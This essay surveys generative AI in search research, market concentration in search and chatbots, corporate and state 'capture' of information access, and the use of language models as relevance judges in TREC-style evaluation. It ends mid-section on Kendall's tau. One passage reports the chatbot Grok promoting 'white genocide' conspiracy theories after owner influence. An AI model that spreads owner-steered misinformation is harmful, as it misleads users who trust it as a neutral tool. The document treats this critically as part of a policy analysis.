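# Generative AI in search research, and corporate and state control over access to information

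## Search engines, generative AI and the meaning of capture

Information retrieval (IR) is the field of computing that studies and builds systems for finding information. Its best-known products are web search engines, but it also covers recommender systems, which pick news, films or goods for users who may not have typed a query. The field grew out of library science and linguistics, and its early researchers worked mostly on indexing large bodies of text so that readers could look up words quickly. People now get information from chatbots as well, and researchers use the wider term information access for all of these. Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja (2026), in *Information Access of the Oppressed*, exclude social media from the term because they consider its main function to be connecting people with one another.

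Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt, have changed both what a search engine can return and how information retrieval (IR) researchers work. Some researchers argue that IR has adopted generative AI without examining it, and that a few firms and governments can make search engines and chatbots serve their own purposes. Others regard generative AI as the future of the field. Judging between these views takes some knowledge of how the systems work, since the argument about control is largely about who runs which part of them.

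### How a search engine works

Google's *How Search Works* describes three stages, the first of which is crawling. The web has no central register of pages, so a program called a crawler follows links from known pages to new ones and downloads what it finds. Site owners can submit lists of their pages or instruct the crawler to keep out. Google's software determines which sites to visit, how often, and how many pages to take from each.

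The next stage is indexing. Google analyses the text, images and video on each page, groups pages with similar content, and picks one page to represent each group. It may then store this information in its web index, a database that runs on thousands of computers. Like the index at the back of a book, a web index records where words occur, so the search engine does not have to read the web again for every query. Google does not guarantee that it will index any page, and poor quality is one of the reasons it gives for leaving a page out.

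When a query arrives, the engine finds matching pages in its index and ranks them by estimated relevance and quality. Google uses hundreds of factors, including the user's location, so a search for bicycle repair shops gives different results in Paris and Hong Kong. Bhaskar Mitra, a search researcher who spent nearly two decades in industry and is now one of its main critics, writes in *Emancipatory Information Retrieval* (2025) that commercial engines also log clicks on an enormous scale and use them to improve their results. The results page shows ranked links, often with advertisements, maps or images around them. Google states that it takes no payment for ranking.

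People at the search company made choices at each of these stages, such as what counts as poor quality or how much weight to give a factor. Searchers don't see those choices, but they do see a list of named sources, and can skip the first and open the fourth.

### What changes when a language model writes the answer

Generative search gives the user an answer written by a language model, with or without links. Without retrieval, the model works only from its parameters, the numbers set during training. If a user asks how to rid a lawn of weeds, the model produces a plausible reply from patterns in its training text. The reply cannot cover events after training ended, and its sentences do not come from particular pages, so a reader who doubts it has no linked source to check.

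In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search engine finds sources before the model writes an answer. Google's guidance to website owners describes how this works in its generative search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The model first turns the user's question into several related queries, which Google calls query fan-out. For a question about a weedy lawn, these might cover the best herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention. Google's ordinary ranking systems then fetch pages from the web index, and the model writes an answer from them and links to some of them. PPC Land's *AI Mode*, a trade-press guide, says the model does not rely on its memory "alone". However, the model's parameters still supply the wording, and they can supply a claim that appears on none of the fetched pages.

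Mitra argues that generative search systems shift the work of judging relevance and trustworthiness from the user to the model. The shift is only partial when answers include links, since a reader can still check the sources. But the reader has to decide to check, whereas a list of links forces anyone who uses it to make some comparison.

Search engines that use RAG still need an index. Google's generative features can show a page only if Google has indexed it and could show it in ordinary results. Someone can therefore steer a generative search engine both through the index and its ranking and through the model's training and the operator's instructions. A firm that runs a chatbot without owning an index controls the model but has to rely on someone else's index.

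### How the field compares systems

To find out whether a new ranking method beats an old one, IR researchers run both on a test collection, which contains a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and relevance judgments, or labels that rate how well a document answers a query. Suppose that, for one query, three of method X's top five documents are labelled relevant, and two of method Y's. X scores 0.6 and Y scores 0.4 on that query, and the method with the higher average over all the queries wins. Many measures also give extra credit for relevant documents near the top. Because the collection stays the same, another laboratory can rerun the test years later and compare its own method on equal terms. People traditionally write the labels, though some researchers now use LLMs. The result is only as reliable as the labels, and it shows only which method does better on that collection. Mitra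 (2026), in *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices*, objects that this procedure treats documents and people's information needs as if they existed independently of the search system, when search engines influence both what people write and what they look for.

### Who owns the main systems

Google dominates web search. In its *Proposed decision* of June 2025, the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), put Google's share of general search queries in the UK above 90% and named Microsoft's Bing as its main competitor. Worldwide, Google had 89.94% and Bing 5.29% in September 2026, according to StatCounter figures in MPGOne's *Search Engines Market Share Statistics*. Google's worldwide share has stayed between roughly 89% and 93% since 2015, according to Search Engine Journal. In the United States, the *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of the US District Court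 for the District of Columbia restates the court's earlier ruling that Google had maintained monopolies.

There are fewer independent search indexes than search brands. DuckDuckGo, marketed on privacy, and Ecosia, marketed on sustainability, license results from Bing, according to Statista's *Online Search*. Baidu leads in China, where Google is unavailable because of disputes over censorship, and Yandex leads in Russia. The CMA (2025) reported widespread concerns that others would find Google's index and its record of trillions of past searches extremely hard to replicate. Some of these concerns no doubt came from interested parties, but smaller engines' dependence on Bing is consistent with them.

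Statcounter's search figures leave out chatbots, whose market is less settled. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT fell from about 76% of worldwide visits to generative AI sites to about 53% in a year, while Google's Gemini rose to more than a quarter. Statcounter (2026) gives ChatGPT 76.85% and Gemini 9% for April 2026, but it counts the visits that chatbots send to other websites, whereas Similarweb counts visits to the chatbots themselves. On either measure, OpenAI and Google together have more than three quarters of the total. But a leader that can lose over twenty points in a year is not entrenched in the way Google is in search, and the 90% figure for search does not apply to chatbots.

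### Capture, old sense and new

The term "capture" comes from the study of regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of regulatory capture as the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". In the textbook case, an agency ends up serving the industry it is supposed to police. The paper argues that technology firms are well placed to capture regulators because their products change fast, they know far more than their regulators do, and a few of them hold most of the resources.

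Critics of AI in search have stretched the word "capture" to mean that a firm, an owner or a government gains the power to make an institution or a platform, such as a research field or a chatbot, serve its own ends. This meaning covers three quite different situations.

Industry can capture research without anyone falsifying a result. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports a finding by Abdalla and Abdalla that the large majority of the computer science faculty they examined had at some point taken money from Big Tech or worked for it. This shows that industry had an opportunity to influence them, but not that it did. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) comes closer to showing an effect. It finds that such papers are cited more and are more insular and more biased towards recent work, though better equipment could explain the citations. *The Risks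 of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) compares the technology industry with tobacco and asbestos companies, which concealed research on the harms of their products for decades, and argues that industry is already manipulating research on information technology. The comparison is suggestive, but manipulation has to be shown case by case, and lenient disclosure rules make that hard.

Capture can also happen slowly and in the open. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) discusses Genesis, a US government programme of AI infrastructure for science, and argues that once most science runs on such infrastructure, questions outside its agenda become slower to pursue, less visible and harder to fund, even though nobody forbids them. Search research has a similar problem. Companies hold the logs that would show which harms users actually encounter, so, as Mitra (2024) observes in *Search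 and Society*, very few studies of fairness in search use them, and researchers rarely get to test a remedy on live users. Mitra worked at Microsoft Research when he wrote that paper, which suggested dismantling some of these technologies. This seems at odds with his later claim that the powerful tolerate only research that does not challenge them. However, he has since left the industry in protest, which may mean that the tolerance had limits.

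The oddest use of "capture" is for an owner's influence over his own platform, since he already controls it. The usual example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which in May 2025 promoted conspiracy theories about "white genocide" in South Africa after Musk had helped to spread them. Newspaper owners have the right to set an editorial line, and the same could be said of chatbot owners. The best reply, I think most critics would agree, is that readers know a newspaper has a line, while people use a search engine or chatbot as a tool and cannot see when someone adjusts it. If so, the owner's influence is objectionable because it is hidden and reaches a large audience, and the word "capture" hardly applies to a small chatbot with an openly declared slant.

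Governments can exert control through law or through purchasing. Mitra and colleagues compare a US executive order of July 2025, which bars federal agencies from buying AI models that incorporate ideas such as critical race theory, with a Chinese technical document that forbids generative models to produce content violating "core socialist values". The Chinese document is considerably more forceful, since it governs what every Chinese model may output to anyone, while the US order threatens a firm with the loss of a customer. This kind of capture is nonetheless worth looking for in democracies as well as autocracies. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, treat authoritarianism as a set of practices, one of which is information control, the monopolising and manipulating of information channels. They compared six AI systems, one each from the United States, the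 United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, and found features that enable such practices under both democratic and autocratic governments. Their cases include licence-plate readers and facial recognition vans, however, so the study offers little evidence about search.

The three situations can also lead to one another. A government may influence a platform through its owner. When a competition authority reduces a firm's control over search, the state is intervening in how people find information.

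### A warning from 1976

This worry is not new. When Belkin and Robertson wrote *Some ethical and political implications of theoretical research in information science* (1976), the field's theory concerned a sender, a text and a recipient whose picture of the world the text changes. Anyone who understands that process well can use it to manipulate people as well as to help them. MacFarlane, Missaoui and colleagues identify advertising and political propaganda as the two uses that troubled Belkin and Robertson most, in *Sender vs Recipient Orientated Information Systems Revisited* (2022).

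As a remedy, they argued that researchers must be willing to limit their inquiry in the public interest, and that for this "we must have a concept of the public interest". Researchers must have that concept before conflicting demands arrive, or they may not recognise the conflict until it is too late. A laboratory with a grant to make advertisements more persuasive, for example, has an interesting technical problem to solve. If it has not decided beforehand what it will not do, nothing in the problem itself will prompt it to stop.

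MacFarlane and colleagues reviewed the later literature on search, social media and recommendation and concluded that events had borne out these fears. The proposed remedy is more disputed. Capurro (1985), in *Moral Issues in Information Science*, took the danger of manipulation seriously but reported a colleague's doubts about ethical codes. The colleague, Stephan Schwarz, thought that good people do not need such codes and bad people will not follow them. Capurro himself held that we do not know in advance what is absolutely good or bad, which is an argument against settling the matter early. Mitra sides largely with Belkin and Robertson but rejects any single social ideology for the field. With "emancipatory IR", search research that aims to challenge oppression, he tries to supply the missing concept while leaving room for many visions. A concept that broad may not help a researcher decide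 which grants to turn down.

### Two claims to test

The critics' case comes down to two claims, which stand or fall separately. Claim A concerns the research field:

1. IR researchers have adopted generative AI widely, in the systems they build and in the experiments that test them.
2. Many of them have not checked whether the models do these jobs well, or asked how the resulting systems affect people.
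3. Adoption without such checks makes the field's measurements less reliable, or narrows its questions to those that suit AI firms.
4. So uncritical adoption of generative AI damages IR research.

Few people would dispute the first premise. *Future of Information Retrieval Research in the Age of Generative AI* (2024), the report of a workshop on the field's direction, gives generative AI a central role in its future. The participants thought search techniques could make AI more robust and trustworthy, and that AI could make search better. They were enthusiastic, but they also worried about trustworthiness, so it is not obvious that they were adopting AI without examining it. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) likewise grants that LLMs may improve search and free people for harder tasks, but warns that nobody yet understands the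 long-term social effects well.

The dispute is over premises 2 and 3. Papers that replace human judges with a model without comparing the two would support premise 2, and routine comparison would count against it. Experiments in which model labels and human labels produce different winners would support premise 3, as would a measurable narrowing of the topics that researchers study. Unchanged winners and a growing number of new questions would weaken it. Defining "uncritical" as "careless enough to do harm" would make Claim A true but empty. To be worth testing, the claim needs a sign of uncritical adoption that is observable before any harm appears, and missing validation is the obvious candidate.

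Claim B concerns the platforms:

1. A few firms and governments control the systems through which most people find information.
2. They can alter what those systems return to suit themselves, and some have done so.
3. Such alterations change what people know or believe.
4. Regulators, researchers and the public have workable means of limiting this control.
5. So control over information access is concentrated, open to abuse and open to resistance.

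The market shares above support the first premise for search, but less firmly for chatbots, where a newcomer built the leading product. The second premise needs evidence that a change in output resulted from someone's order, such as a leaked instruction, a published rule or an admission. A suspicious answer is not enough, because models also make mistakes by accident. On the third premise, Mitra and colleagues cite research by Epstein and Robertson (2015) on how search results can influence voting preferences, and they fear that AI persuasion, the power of generated text to change beliefs, will add to the effect. This premise would be stronger if the shifts lasted outside the laboratory, and weaker if they faded within days or disappeared once people heard other sources.

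The fourth premise is the least secure. Mitra concedes that IR researchers have no power to make a company deploy their remedies. A rival engine that wins users with data a court forced Google to share would support the premise, as would an owner who backs down after being exposed. Orders that firms comply with only formally would weaken it, as would a public alternative that nobody uses. If only this premise is false, the critics would be right about the problem but have no programme for fixing it.

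## The proposal to replace search engines with language models

In May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, four Google researchers proposed replacing the web index with a single language model. In *Rethinking Search*, Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021) described a model that would do all the work of a search engine and answer questions as well as a human expert could. They called it a research proposal, not a plan for any Google product. Critics within information retrieval soon objected, and the dispute has been as much about what search is for as about whether the technology works.

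### A model in place of an index

Metzler and colleagues complained that search engines leave too much work to the user. Someone who asks about the health benefits and risks of red wine gets a list of documents to read and compare, whereas an expert would answer the question directly. Language models could already write a fluent answer in 2021, but the researchers called them "dilettantes" because they made things up and could not cite sources for what they wrote.

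"Rethinking Search" attributes language models' inability to cite sources to how they learn. A language model learns which words go together, so it picks up from thousands of pages that the sky is blue, but it does not learn which pages contain the statement. The paper therefore proposes a "corpus model", which would also learn how words relate to documents and how documents relate to one another. In the simplest version, every document would get an identifier that the model handles like a word. Given a query, the model would write the identifiers of relevant documents. Given an identifier, it would write a summary of that document or the identifiers of similar ones. Asked about the health benefits and risks of red wine, it would set out the evidence on both sides and cite its sources. Training the model would replace building an index, and running it would replace both retrieval and ranking.

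The first obstacle the paper describes is the model's size. The last layer of a language model holds a row of parameters for every symbol the model can write, so adding an identifier for each web page would make the model bigger. If a row has 1,000 numbers, a billion web pages would add a trillion parameters, nearly six times the total in GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Building identifiers from shorter pieces would avoid this, but nobody knew how well it would work on the whole web.

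Keeping the model current looked even harder. A search engine adds a page by creating entries in its index and removes the page by deleting them. A model has to learn a new page through further training, which can damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Making a model forget one page completely, as privacy law may require, was an open problem. Engineers can also usually work out why a traditional engine returned a bad result and add a rule to fix it, but with a neural network they often don't know what to change.

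### What people do when they search

Chirag Shah and Emily Bender, both at the University of Washington, replied in *Situating Search* (2022) that the proposal misunderstood both language models and search. They also criticized two products that Google had announced in 2021, a conversational model called LaMDA and a search system called MUM.

Shah and Bender's technical objection rests on an argument that Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. A language pairs forms with meanings, but a model trained only on text encounters only the forms. It therefore cannot learn what the words are about, however much text it processes. Metzler and colleagues had listed reasoning about arithmetic and time among the problems still to solve. Shah and Bender called this a category error, arguing that a model that gets a sum right has only reproduced a suitable string from its training text.

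This part of the argument has not held up well. Language models now prove research-level theorems that a proof checker confirms, which is hard to explain as repetition of strings they had already seen. One can still argue that the models do not understand their proofs, but the objection was meant to show that they could not do such work at all.

The other objection does not depend on what models can do. Even a model that never erred would serve people badly, Shah and Bender thought, because people often search without having a question that an answer would settle. They drew on the search researcher Gary Marchionini, who distinguishes looking something up from learning and investigating, and on a framework by Nicholas Belkin and colleagues, which describes a search by four two-way choices:

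- whether the person is after a known item or is scanning a range of items
- whether the person wants to pick something or to learn
- whether the person can specify the target or would only recognise it
- whether the person wants the information itself or a description of the sources

These give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 strategies, and a person may use several of them in one sitting.

When someone searches for "Who can help me avoid being evicted?", the relevant pages come from governments, religious and secular charities, and companies that prey on people in trouble. A results page shows these side by side, so the searcher learns what kinds of help exist and can begin to tell them apart. A language model's answer might merge several of them and link to one or two. I think this is the critics' best example, because the problem remains even if every sentence in the answer is true.

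Their example of a telephone advice nurse has held up less well. In the United States the right number depends on the caller's hospital or insurer, but each hospital's website says only that "you" can call. A results page at least shows which organisation each number belongs to. They predicted that a dialogue system would probably give a number without that information, and that it would take "science-fiction level advances" to build one that could act as a librarian and ask about the caller's insurance. Chatbots can now ask that kind of question and then look up the insurer's page. They don't always ask, so they may still give the wrong number, but the design no longer makes this unavoidable.

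Shah and Bender also worried that searchers would lose sight of sources. People can ask who wrote each item on a results page and what the list leaves out, but a single confident answer gives them much less to question. Metzler and colleagues had anticipated some of this and wanted answers to cite sources and present both sides of a controversy. Shah and Bender countered that nothing in the design tied a citation to the sentence it was meant to support, and that presenting "both sides" would not show readers how much support each side has.

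Some of their evidence applies to more than language models. In 2021 Google answered the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which some 40 million people speak. As they say, a good system would have challenged the question. But Google had taken the answer from a web page, and they concede that ordinary results pages can also present prejudice as fact. The mistake was presenting one text as the answer, which a search company can do with or without a language model.

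### A technology before its uses

Two years later, in *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), Shah and Bender criticized their own colleagues rather than Google. They warned that the field was "rushing ahead with a technology" without enough study of what people would use it for and what the consequences would be. This is close to the second premise of Claim A, that IR researchers adopted generative AI without checking it.

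Shah and Bender began from research showing that users want relevance, novelty, speed, personalisation, interaction and transparency. The studies they cite do not all support their argument. In a survey of more than 1,300 crowd workers, 61% could not imagine a search engine that gave up speed for quality. In another study, 89 adults had to find a suitable clinical trial. Among those with low health literacy, 33% succeeded with a conversational agent to guide them, and none succeeded with an ordinary search engine. A conversational interface can evidently help the very people they fear it will mislead, at least when it guides the search rather than replacing it.

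The most distinctive idea in *Envisioning Information Access Systems* is that a little effort, which the paper calls friction, is good for the searcher. Choosing among results gives people a chance to notice a bad source or realise they asked the wrong question. The idea is plausible, but the paper supports it more by argument than by experiment. An experiment could test it by comparing what people remember and which errors they catch after reading a list of results versus a finished answer.

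Shah and Bender accept some uses of language models in search. They see no problem with using one to turn words into numbers that help an engine match related terms, since the user still sees the documents. Using one to rephrase a query makes the search somewhat less transparent. They see high risk in having one write the answer, and they think that retrieving documents first reduces this risk but does not remove it. They would accept a use as beneficial and safe only on four conditions: the form of the text matters but its content does not, fluent output would not mislead anyone, someone can filter out harmful bias, and the makers did not steal data, exploit workers or waste energy and water. Hardly any commercial model could meet the last condition. A researcher who accepts all four therefore has a reason to avoid commercial models altogether, but gets little help in choosing between better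 and worse ways of using them.

### The case for adoption

Existing search engines have faults that the critics tend to overlook. Zhai (2024), in *Large Language Models and Future of Information Retrieval*, observes that people search for things they know little about, so they often cannot guess the words that a useful document contains. They have also learned to type keywords instead of questions to suit the search engine. A language model can suggest better terms and prompt them to specify whether "jaguar" means the animal or the car. Zhai would use the model to help searchers write a good query, which an ordinary engine can then run. Searchers would still see the documents and would also learn something, which satisfies much of what Shah and Bender ask for.

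He also proposes a way to make matching explainable. An engine normally gives a document one score. Zhai splits the score into attributes of what the person needs and attributes of the item on offer:

p(match | N, I) = Σ_A Σ_B p(A | N) × p(B | I) × p(match | A, B)

Here N is the need, I is the item, A is an attribute of the need and B an attribute of the item. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that someone wants a laptop for travel, and that a shop's description makes it 70% likely that a laptop weighs three pounds and 30% likely that it weighs four. If a three-pound laptop suits travel with probability 0.95 and a four-pound one with probability 0.6, the match is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.845. When Zhai gave ChatGPT such pairs, its answers were confident about three pounds and less certain about four, and they included reasons. The system can then show the user that it chose this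 laptop for its weight, and the user can reply that weight does not matter. A few exchanges with ChatGPT demonstrate the idea but are not an experiment, and a request for help against eviction has no such clear-cut attributes. Still, the proposal shows that someone can favour language models and take opacity seriously.

Zhai nonetheless denies that language models will replace search engines. He argues that retraining a model every minute to keep it up to date is not feasible. He compares a model working alone to a student taking a closed-book exam. He says future models should work more like a student in an open-book exam, using a search engine on the user's behalf and reserving their parameters for knowledge that is hard to look up.

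*Future of Information Retrieval Research in the Age of Generative AI* came out of a July 2024 workshop that shows how far this outlook had spread. The Computing Community Consortium (CCC) supported the workshop, which was held in Washington right after the field's main conference. The 44 experts who attended, 24 of them primarily from information retrieval, set out eight research directions, including evaluation, personalisation, AI agents and social ramifications. The organisers noted that Google Scholar had indexed over 6,000 papers related to "retrieval-augmented generation" in about two years.

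Whether the workshop's agenda was uncritical adoption depends on which questions one expects a careful field to ask. The group on social ramifications wanted researchers to work with social scientists, lawyers and civil society to consider effects on society before, during and after development, which is more care than the critics' account would suggest. But none of the eight directions concerns whether generative AI belongs in information access, a question Shah and Bender had raised three months earlier. The group on personalisation even called for recommender systems that "persuade their users", with explanation and transparency, which comes close to the danger that Belkin and Robertson described in 1976. However, the organisers had limited the workshop to the overlap between IR and generative AI, so its agenda is not evidence that researchers had dropped everything else.

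Later work suggests that the field's old problems remain despite the change of method. *Domain-specific Information Retrieval* (Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury, 2026) describes professional searches that last for hours or days. Missing an earlier invention in a patent search can have legal repercussions, and a medical reviewer who misses a trial may reach the wrong conclusion about a treatment. Medical reviewers must also publish their exact queries so that others can repeat the search. In surveys, such professionals liked precise Boolean queries (terms joined by AND, OR and NOT) and were ambivalent about relevance ranking. A chatbot's single answer does not fit this work, which supports Shah and Bender's claim that search takes many forms.

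*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (2026) makes the same point about medical chatbots. Language models have improved enormously, but the core of retrieval has not. It typically still relies on BM25, a formula that scores a document by the query words it contains, or on newer methods that compare numerical representations of meaning and often need to be combined with BM25 to match its robustness. A better model may stop inventing facts, but it still cannot use a study that the search step failed to find, and the reader of a fluent answer cannot tell that the study is missing.

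*LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (2026) goes further and treats retrieved documents as input for a language model instead of reading for a person. On this view, a document is useful only if it improves the model's reasoning, and retrieving too many documents can do harm by burying useful passages. IR research would still be needed, but it would serve models rather than people directly. Results that suit a model may not suit a person, who may never see them.

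In the *Report on the Search Futures Workshop at ECIR 2026*, by Azzopardi, Clarke and colleagues, Leif Azzopardi and Adam Roegiest argue that people are starting to "grow" information instead of finding it, by prompting a model and refining its output. They want the field to move on because they think ranking and query formulation are no longer enough for these users. But the first danger they name is the loss of "epistemic friction", the conflicting sources and visible origins that make people compare. This is also Shah and Bender's main worry.

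### Which predictions held

As Metzler and colleagues expected, Google and its rivals now answer questions in prose, often with citations, much as in the red-wine example. But they have so far been wrong about how these systems would work. Google's generative features still fetch pages from its web index, and Verberne and colleagues treat retrieval as a necessary part of any conversational engine. The problems of updating and forgetting that the 2021 paper listed largely explain why retrieval is still used.

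As Zhai expected, models now use search engines as tools. But people began using chatbots directly before models became explainable, whereas he had thought models would mostly remain components of other systems until then.

Shah and Bender rightly expected Google and others to press on despite their warnings. They misjudged the models' abilities, and the popularity of chatbots has weakened their suggestion that an expert that answers directly was only "a technologist's dream". Their prediction about sources has partly come true. Retrieval gives the model real pages to cite, so the link between sentence and source is stronger than they feared, but the model can still misreport a page, and the reader sees a selection that someone else made. The error rate of Google's AI answers and the amount of traffic they take from websites concern one firm's product and do not settle the argument over design.

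### Three risks to research

Mitra, Henriette Cramer and Olya Gurevich list five kinds of harm in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*. One of these, "innovation decay", concerns the research field itself, and they attribute it to industry capture and the pollution of research artefacts.

Industry capture, as they describe it, happens because only a few companies have the computing power and data to build large models, so academics who want to study such models must stay on good terms with those companies. Models that anyone can download are of limited help, because a university can find new uses for them but cannot afford to rebuild them on different principles. Students who hope for industry jobs choose topics that suit those employers. Critics spend their time cataloguing the harms of each new release and have none left for designing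 alternatives. If the technology then disappoints, the money already spent encourages further spending.

At the CCC workshop, 9 of the 44 experts came from industry, 30 from universities and 5 from government. Of the eight organisers whom Azzopardi and colleagues list with affiliations, four have a company affiliation. Both samples are small and consist of people who were invited or volunteered. In the neighbouring field of natural language processing, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) examined 78,187 papers and found that industry's presence among authors had grown by 180% between 2017 and 2022. A few companies accounted for most of the industry papers, and they also funded academics through grants and internships.

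Counting company researchers measures industry's presence in the field but does not show capture. All four people who proposed abolishing the index worked for Google, which is consistent with capture. But all three people who wrote the list of risks also worked for companies, Mitra at Microsoft Research and the others at the start-up PaperMoon AI, and Zhai, who wants the field to adopt language models, is an academic. Showing capture would require comparing the topics of researchers who take company money with those of similar researchers who do not, and checking whether the difference grows after the money arrives.

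The evidence on access to data is firmer. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, journalists identified one of the users, and AOL withdrew the data. Companies have been wary of releasing search data since. Microsoft's ORCAS data set of 2020, which Mitra helped to create, contains some 18 million pairs of a query and a document that people clicked on, but nothing about who searched or what they did next. The data are good for training a ranking method and nearly useless for finding out whom a search engine harms. Privacy is a respectable reason for companies to withhold the rest, but as a result outsiders can study little beyond the questions for which companies release data.

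In August 2025, Microsoft closed the Bing Search APIs, which let outside programs send Bing a query and receive its ranked results. It pointed customers to a service that feeds search results to a language model. Many laboratories lost one of the few official ways to compare ranked lists or build experimental systems on top of a large index, and the replacement suits research on generative AI. I find this the most telling evidence on industry capture, whether or not Microsoft was thinking about researchers. It shows that researchers depend on the company's product decisions, but a change in what they study would still have to be demonstrated.

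*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026), published in *Nature*, examined whether AI narrows the topics scientists study, using 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences rather than search research. Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify the papers that relied on AI. Checked against experts' labels, it scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms. They measured breadth by placing papers in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together and calculating how much of it a group of papers covered. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. However, the range of topics shrank by 4.63% with AI adoption, and scientists' engagement with one another's work fell by 22%.

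The drop in range is modest, and the comparison is observational, so ambitious scientists may simply have been quicker to take up AI. The study also counts decades of older machine learning as AI, and it does not examine IR. But it suggests that AI draws researchers to problems that already have plenty of data, and IR researchers have the same incentive, since large data sets come mostly from companies.

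The evidence on whether generative AI has narrowed IR research is mixed. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* reports that research now centres on language models while core retrieval improves slowly, as one would expect if generative AI were crowding out other work. But generative AI has also given the field questions it did not have in 2020, such as how to simulate a user well enough to test a conversational system, the subject of a new shared task in 2026. Whether IR has narrowed may depend on what one counts, since it probably has more questions than before, but more of them are about one technology.

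The pollution of research artefacts is the least developed item on the list. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich use the term for papers and peer reviews written by language models, and they admit to having more questions than answers. The practice is common. Liang and colleagues estimated that by early 2024 language models had substantially altered up to 17.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts. That figure does not distinguish researchers who wanted help with poor English from those who wanted a paper without doing the work, and only the second group pollutes research.

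The test collection is the most important artefact in IR because everyone's results depend on it. Participants in the CCC workshop wanted to explore how far language models can take over labelling documents as relevant or not. A paper with a machine-polished abstract may still report a sound experiment, but if a model also supplies the labels, its labelling errors affect the results.

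## Language models as judges in search experiments

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1991, supplies many of the test collections that information retrieval researchers use. Until recently, people made all its relevance judgments. In 2024 the organisers of one TREC competition also had a language model label documents for all 301 queries, while human assessors working without its help labelled documents for 27. The organisers concluded that the model could replace the human assessors, but two researchers who examined the same data disagreed.

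### How people build a test collection

TREC took its method from experiments that Cyril Cleverdon ran at Cranfield in the 1960s. As Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, explains from inside NIST, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The organisers fix a set of documents and a set of topics. A topic describes what a person wants to know, usually at more length than a query.
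2. Research teams run their search systems on the topics and send in ranked lists, called runs.
3. For each topic, the organisers collect the top documents from every run and remove duplicates. This is the pool.
4. An assessor, normally the person who invented the topic, reads every document in the pool and labels it.
5. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant.
6. The organisers score each run against the labels and rank the systems.

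Pooling leaves few enough passages for people to read. The 2024 competition used 113 million passages, but pooling the top 20 from each run left about 330 per topic to read. Even so, the reading for a typical competition takes six contractors two to four weeks.

The assessors in 2024 used four grades, from 0 for a passage unrelated to the query to 3 for one devoted to answering it. A common way to turn grades into a score is nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). The simplest version divides each document's grade by log₂(rank + 1), so that documents near the top count for more, then adds up the results and divides the total by the highest possible total. If a system returns documents with grades 3, 0 and 2, in that order, its total is 3/1 + 0 + 2/2 = 4. The ideal order, 3, 2, 0, gives 3/1 + 2/1.58 = 4.26, so the system's nDCG is 4/4.26 = 0.94. nDCG@20 counts only the first 20 results.

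### How a model takes the assessor's place

*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) reports that Bing had used language models for most of its offline measurements since late 2022, alongside expert human labellers. The engineers send the model a prompt with the grading scale, the query, the text of one document, and sometimes a fuller description of what the searcher wants. The prompt also includes instructions to consider the searcher's intent, score how well the document matches it and how trustworthy the document is, and then give a final grade. A program saves that grade as the label.

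Thomas and colleagues tested a language model as a judge on 3,000 query and document pairs that TREC assessors had labelled for a 2004 collection. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across 32 versions of the prompt, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Two groups of trained human assessors in an older study had reached 0.52 with each other, so the best prompts agreed with the TREC assessors at least as well as people usually agree with one another. But when the researchers reworded the best prompt in 42 ways without changing its meaning, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and they could not tell from the wording which versions would do well. Finding a good prompt therefore requires some human labels.

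The Bing team's more striking result comes from its own data, about 2.5 million pairs of search results rated by real searchers. Judged against those ratings, the model's labels were 28% more accurate than a typical crowd worker's, and Microsoft employees' labels were 24% more accurate. The model's labels cost a twentieth as much as the crowd workers', while employees' labels cost eight times as much as the crowd workers'. Outsiders cannot check these figures because the data and the version of GPT-4 are private, and all four researchers worked for Microsoft. Still, this is a better test than most academic ones because the people doing the searches judged the results. One of the four researchers was Mitra, a leading critic of the industry.

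In *UMBRELA*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Bing's method as free software using OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested it on five years of TREC data. The model's agreement with human assessors on individual labels was only fair, with kappa between 0.31 and 0.37 on the four-grade scale. It gave the same grade to about 30% of the passages that people had marked "highly relevant". Human error caused some of the disagreement. For example, an assessor had given the top grade to a passage describing the Thai flag for a query about the daily life of Thai people.

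Poor agreement between model and human labels may not matter, because researchers mostly want to know which system is better, and errors on single documents can cancel out over many queries. Most of the argument about model judges is therefore about how closely their rankings of systems match the rankings based on human labels.

### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings of the same systems agree. Take every possible pair of systems and check whether both rankings put the same one ahead. If they agree on C pairs and disagree on D, then

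tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1. The share of pairs that swap places is (1 − tau)/2.

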